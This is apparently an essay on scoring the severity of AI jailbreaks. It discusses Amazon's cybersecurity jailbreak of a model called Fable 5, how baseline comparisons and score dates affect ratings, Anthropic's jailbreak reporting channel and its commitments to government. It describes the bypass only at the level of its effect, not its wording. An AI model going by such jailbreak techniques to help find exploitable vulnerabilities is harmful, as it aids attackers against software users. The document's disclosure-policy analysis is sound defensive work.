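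Vendors could avoid much of this by recording two scores, one for current severity and one for severity if the technique leaked. A large difference between the two means that secrecy is the main thing keeping the current score down, so the flaw needs an early repair. That secrecy can end quickly. Within six days of Fable 5's release, a news headline contained the wording of the request used in Amazon's technique. Even without the headline, Anthropic would probably have given the technique a high score for discoverability, since its rule also covers techniques easy enough to find that they might as well be public.

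### What counts as an existing tool

A jailbreak's score depends even more on which tools reviewers compare it with. If Anthropic's retest was right, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing that weaker models could not already provide. It would then score CJS-0 ("informational"), regardless of its simplicity and the publicity. Yet this was the bypass that led the government to restrict a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic designed the scale in response.

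A reviewer who compared Fable 5 only with conventional scanners might reach a different result. Scanners are good at recognising known vulnerabilities but may miss those that Amazon's researchers had planted in new code, so a model that found them would have added something. Anthropic's choice to include other AI models in the comparison seems right, since attackers can use them too. However, each time a vendor releases a more capable model without strong safeguards, the baseline rises for everyone, and later jailbreaks that provide the same help get lower scores even though the danger to the public has not fallen and may well have risen.

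Reviewers also need a rule for whether a rival model counts as an existing tool if it would have to be jailbroken first. Anthropic wrote that other models found the vulnerabilities in the demonstration "without requiring a bypass", which makes the comparison fair in this case. But if a jailbroken GPT model counted as an existing tool when someone jailbroke Claude, and vice versa, each vendor could use the other's failure to excuse its own.

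Scores also go out of date. Moussouris expected many foreign and open models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in June could therefore drop to CJS-0 by December even if nobody fixed it. A published score should include a date and a list of the tools reviewers used for comparison. Another tester could then repeat the comparison and dispute the result, which was hardly possible with Amazon's report in June.

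### An open channel and promises to the government

Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 around the time the model returned. Its terms are much better for testers than those of the biology bounties, which require indefinite NDAs. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected vendors about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic grades submissions on its severity scale.

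The channel pays nothing, although El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) calls it a bug bounty. Skilled testers may prefer the paid biology programme. Having to agree on a publication date is also weaker protection than CERT/CC's 45-day rule if Anthropic keeps asking for more time. Still, the channel shows that a vendor can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without demanding permanent silence.

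Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made this channel more open than its biology programme because the government had pressured it over cybersecurity. The timing fits their explanation. There is also a technical reason for the difference. A software vulnerability becomes less useful to attackers as people install patches, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous.

Anthropic also made several promises to the US government when the controls ended. Anthropic will:

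- give designated government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing;
- provide its reports on threats before publishing them, and take part in the government's vulnerability clearinghouse;
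- supply staff and computing power for joint research.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It requires Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy it admits has hurt it with customers.

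These promises should make it less likely that officials first hear of a serious jailbreak from a competitor. But they depend heavily on what Anthropic considers "significant". If it used its own scale to decide, it might never have had to report Amazon's technique, because a CJS-0 finding is informational. Officials might disagree with that grade, as they apparently did in June. It would be safer for Anthropic to tell officials about every jailbreak that another company or an outside expert considers serious, and to include its own score and the comparison behind it.

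In July the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which Moussouris describes as a federal body for coordinating scans, validating findings and prioritizing repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Axios had expected it to sort reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections as well. If it does, its staff will need to choose which tools to use as a baseline before they can tell a vendor how urgent a jailbreak is.
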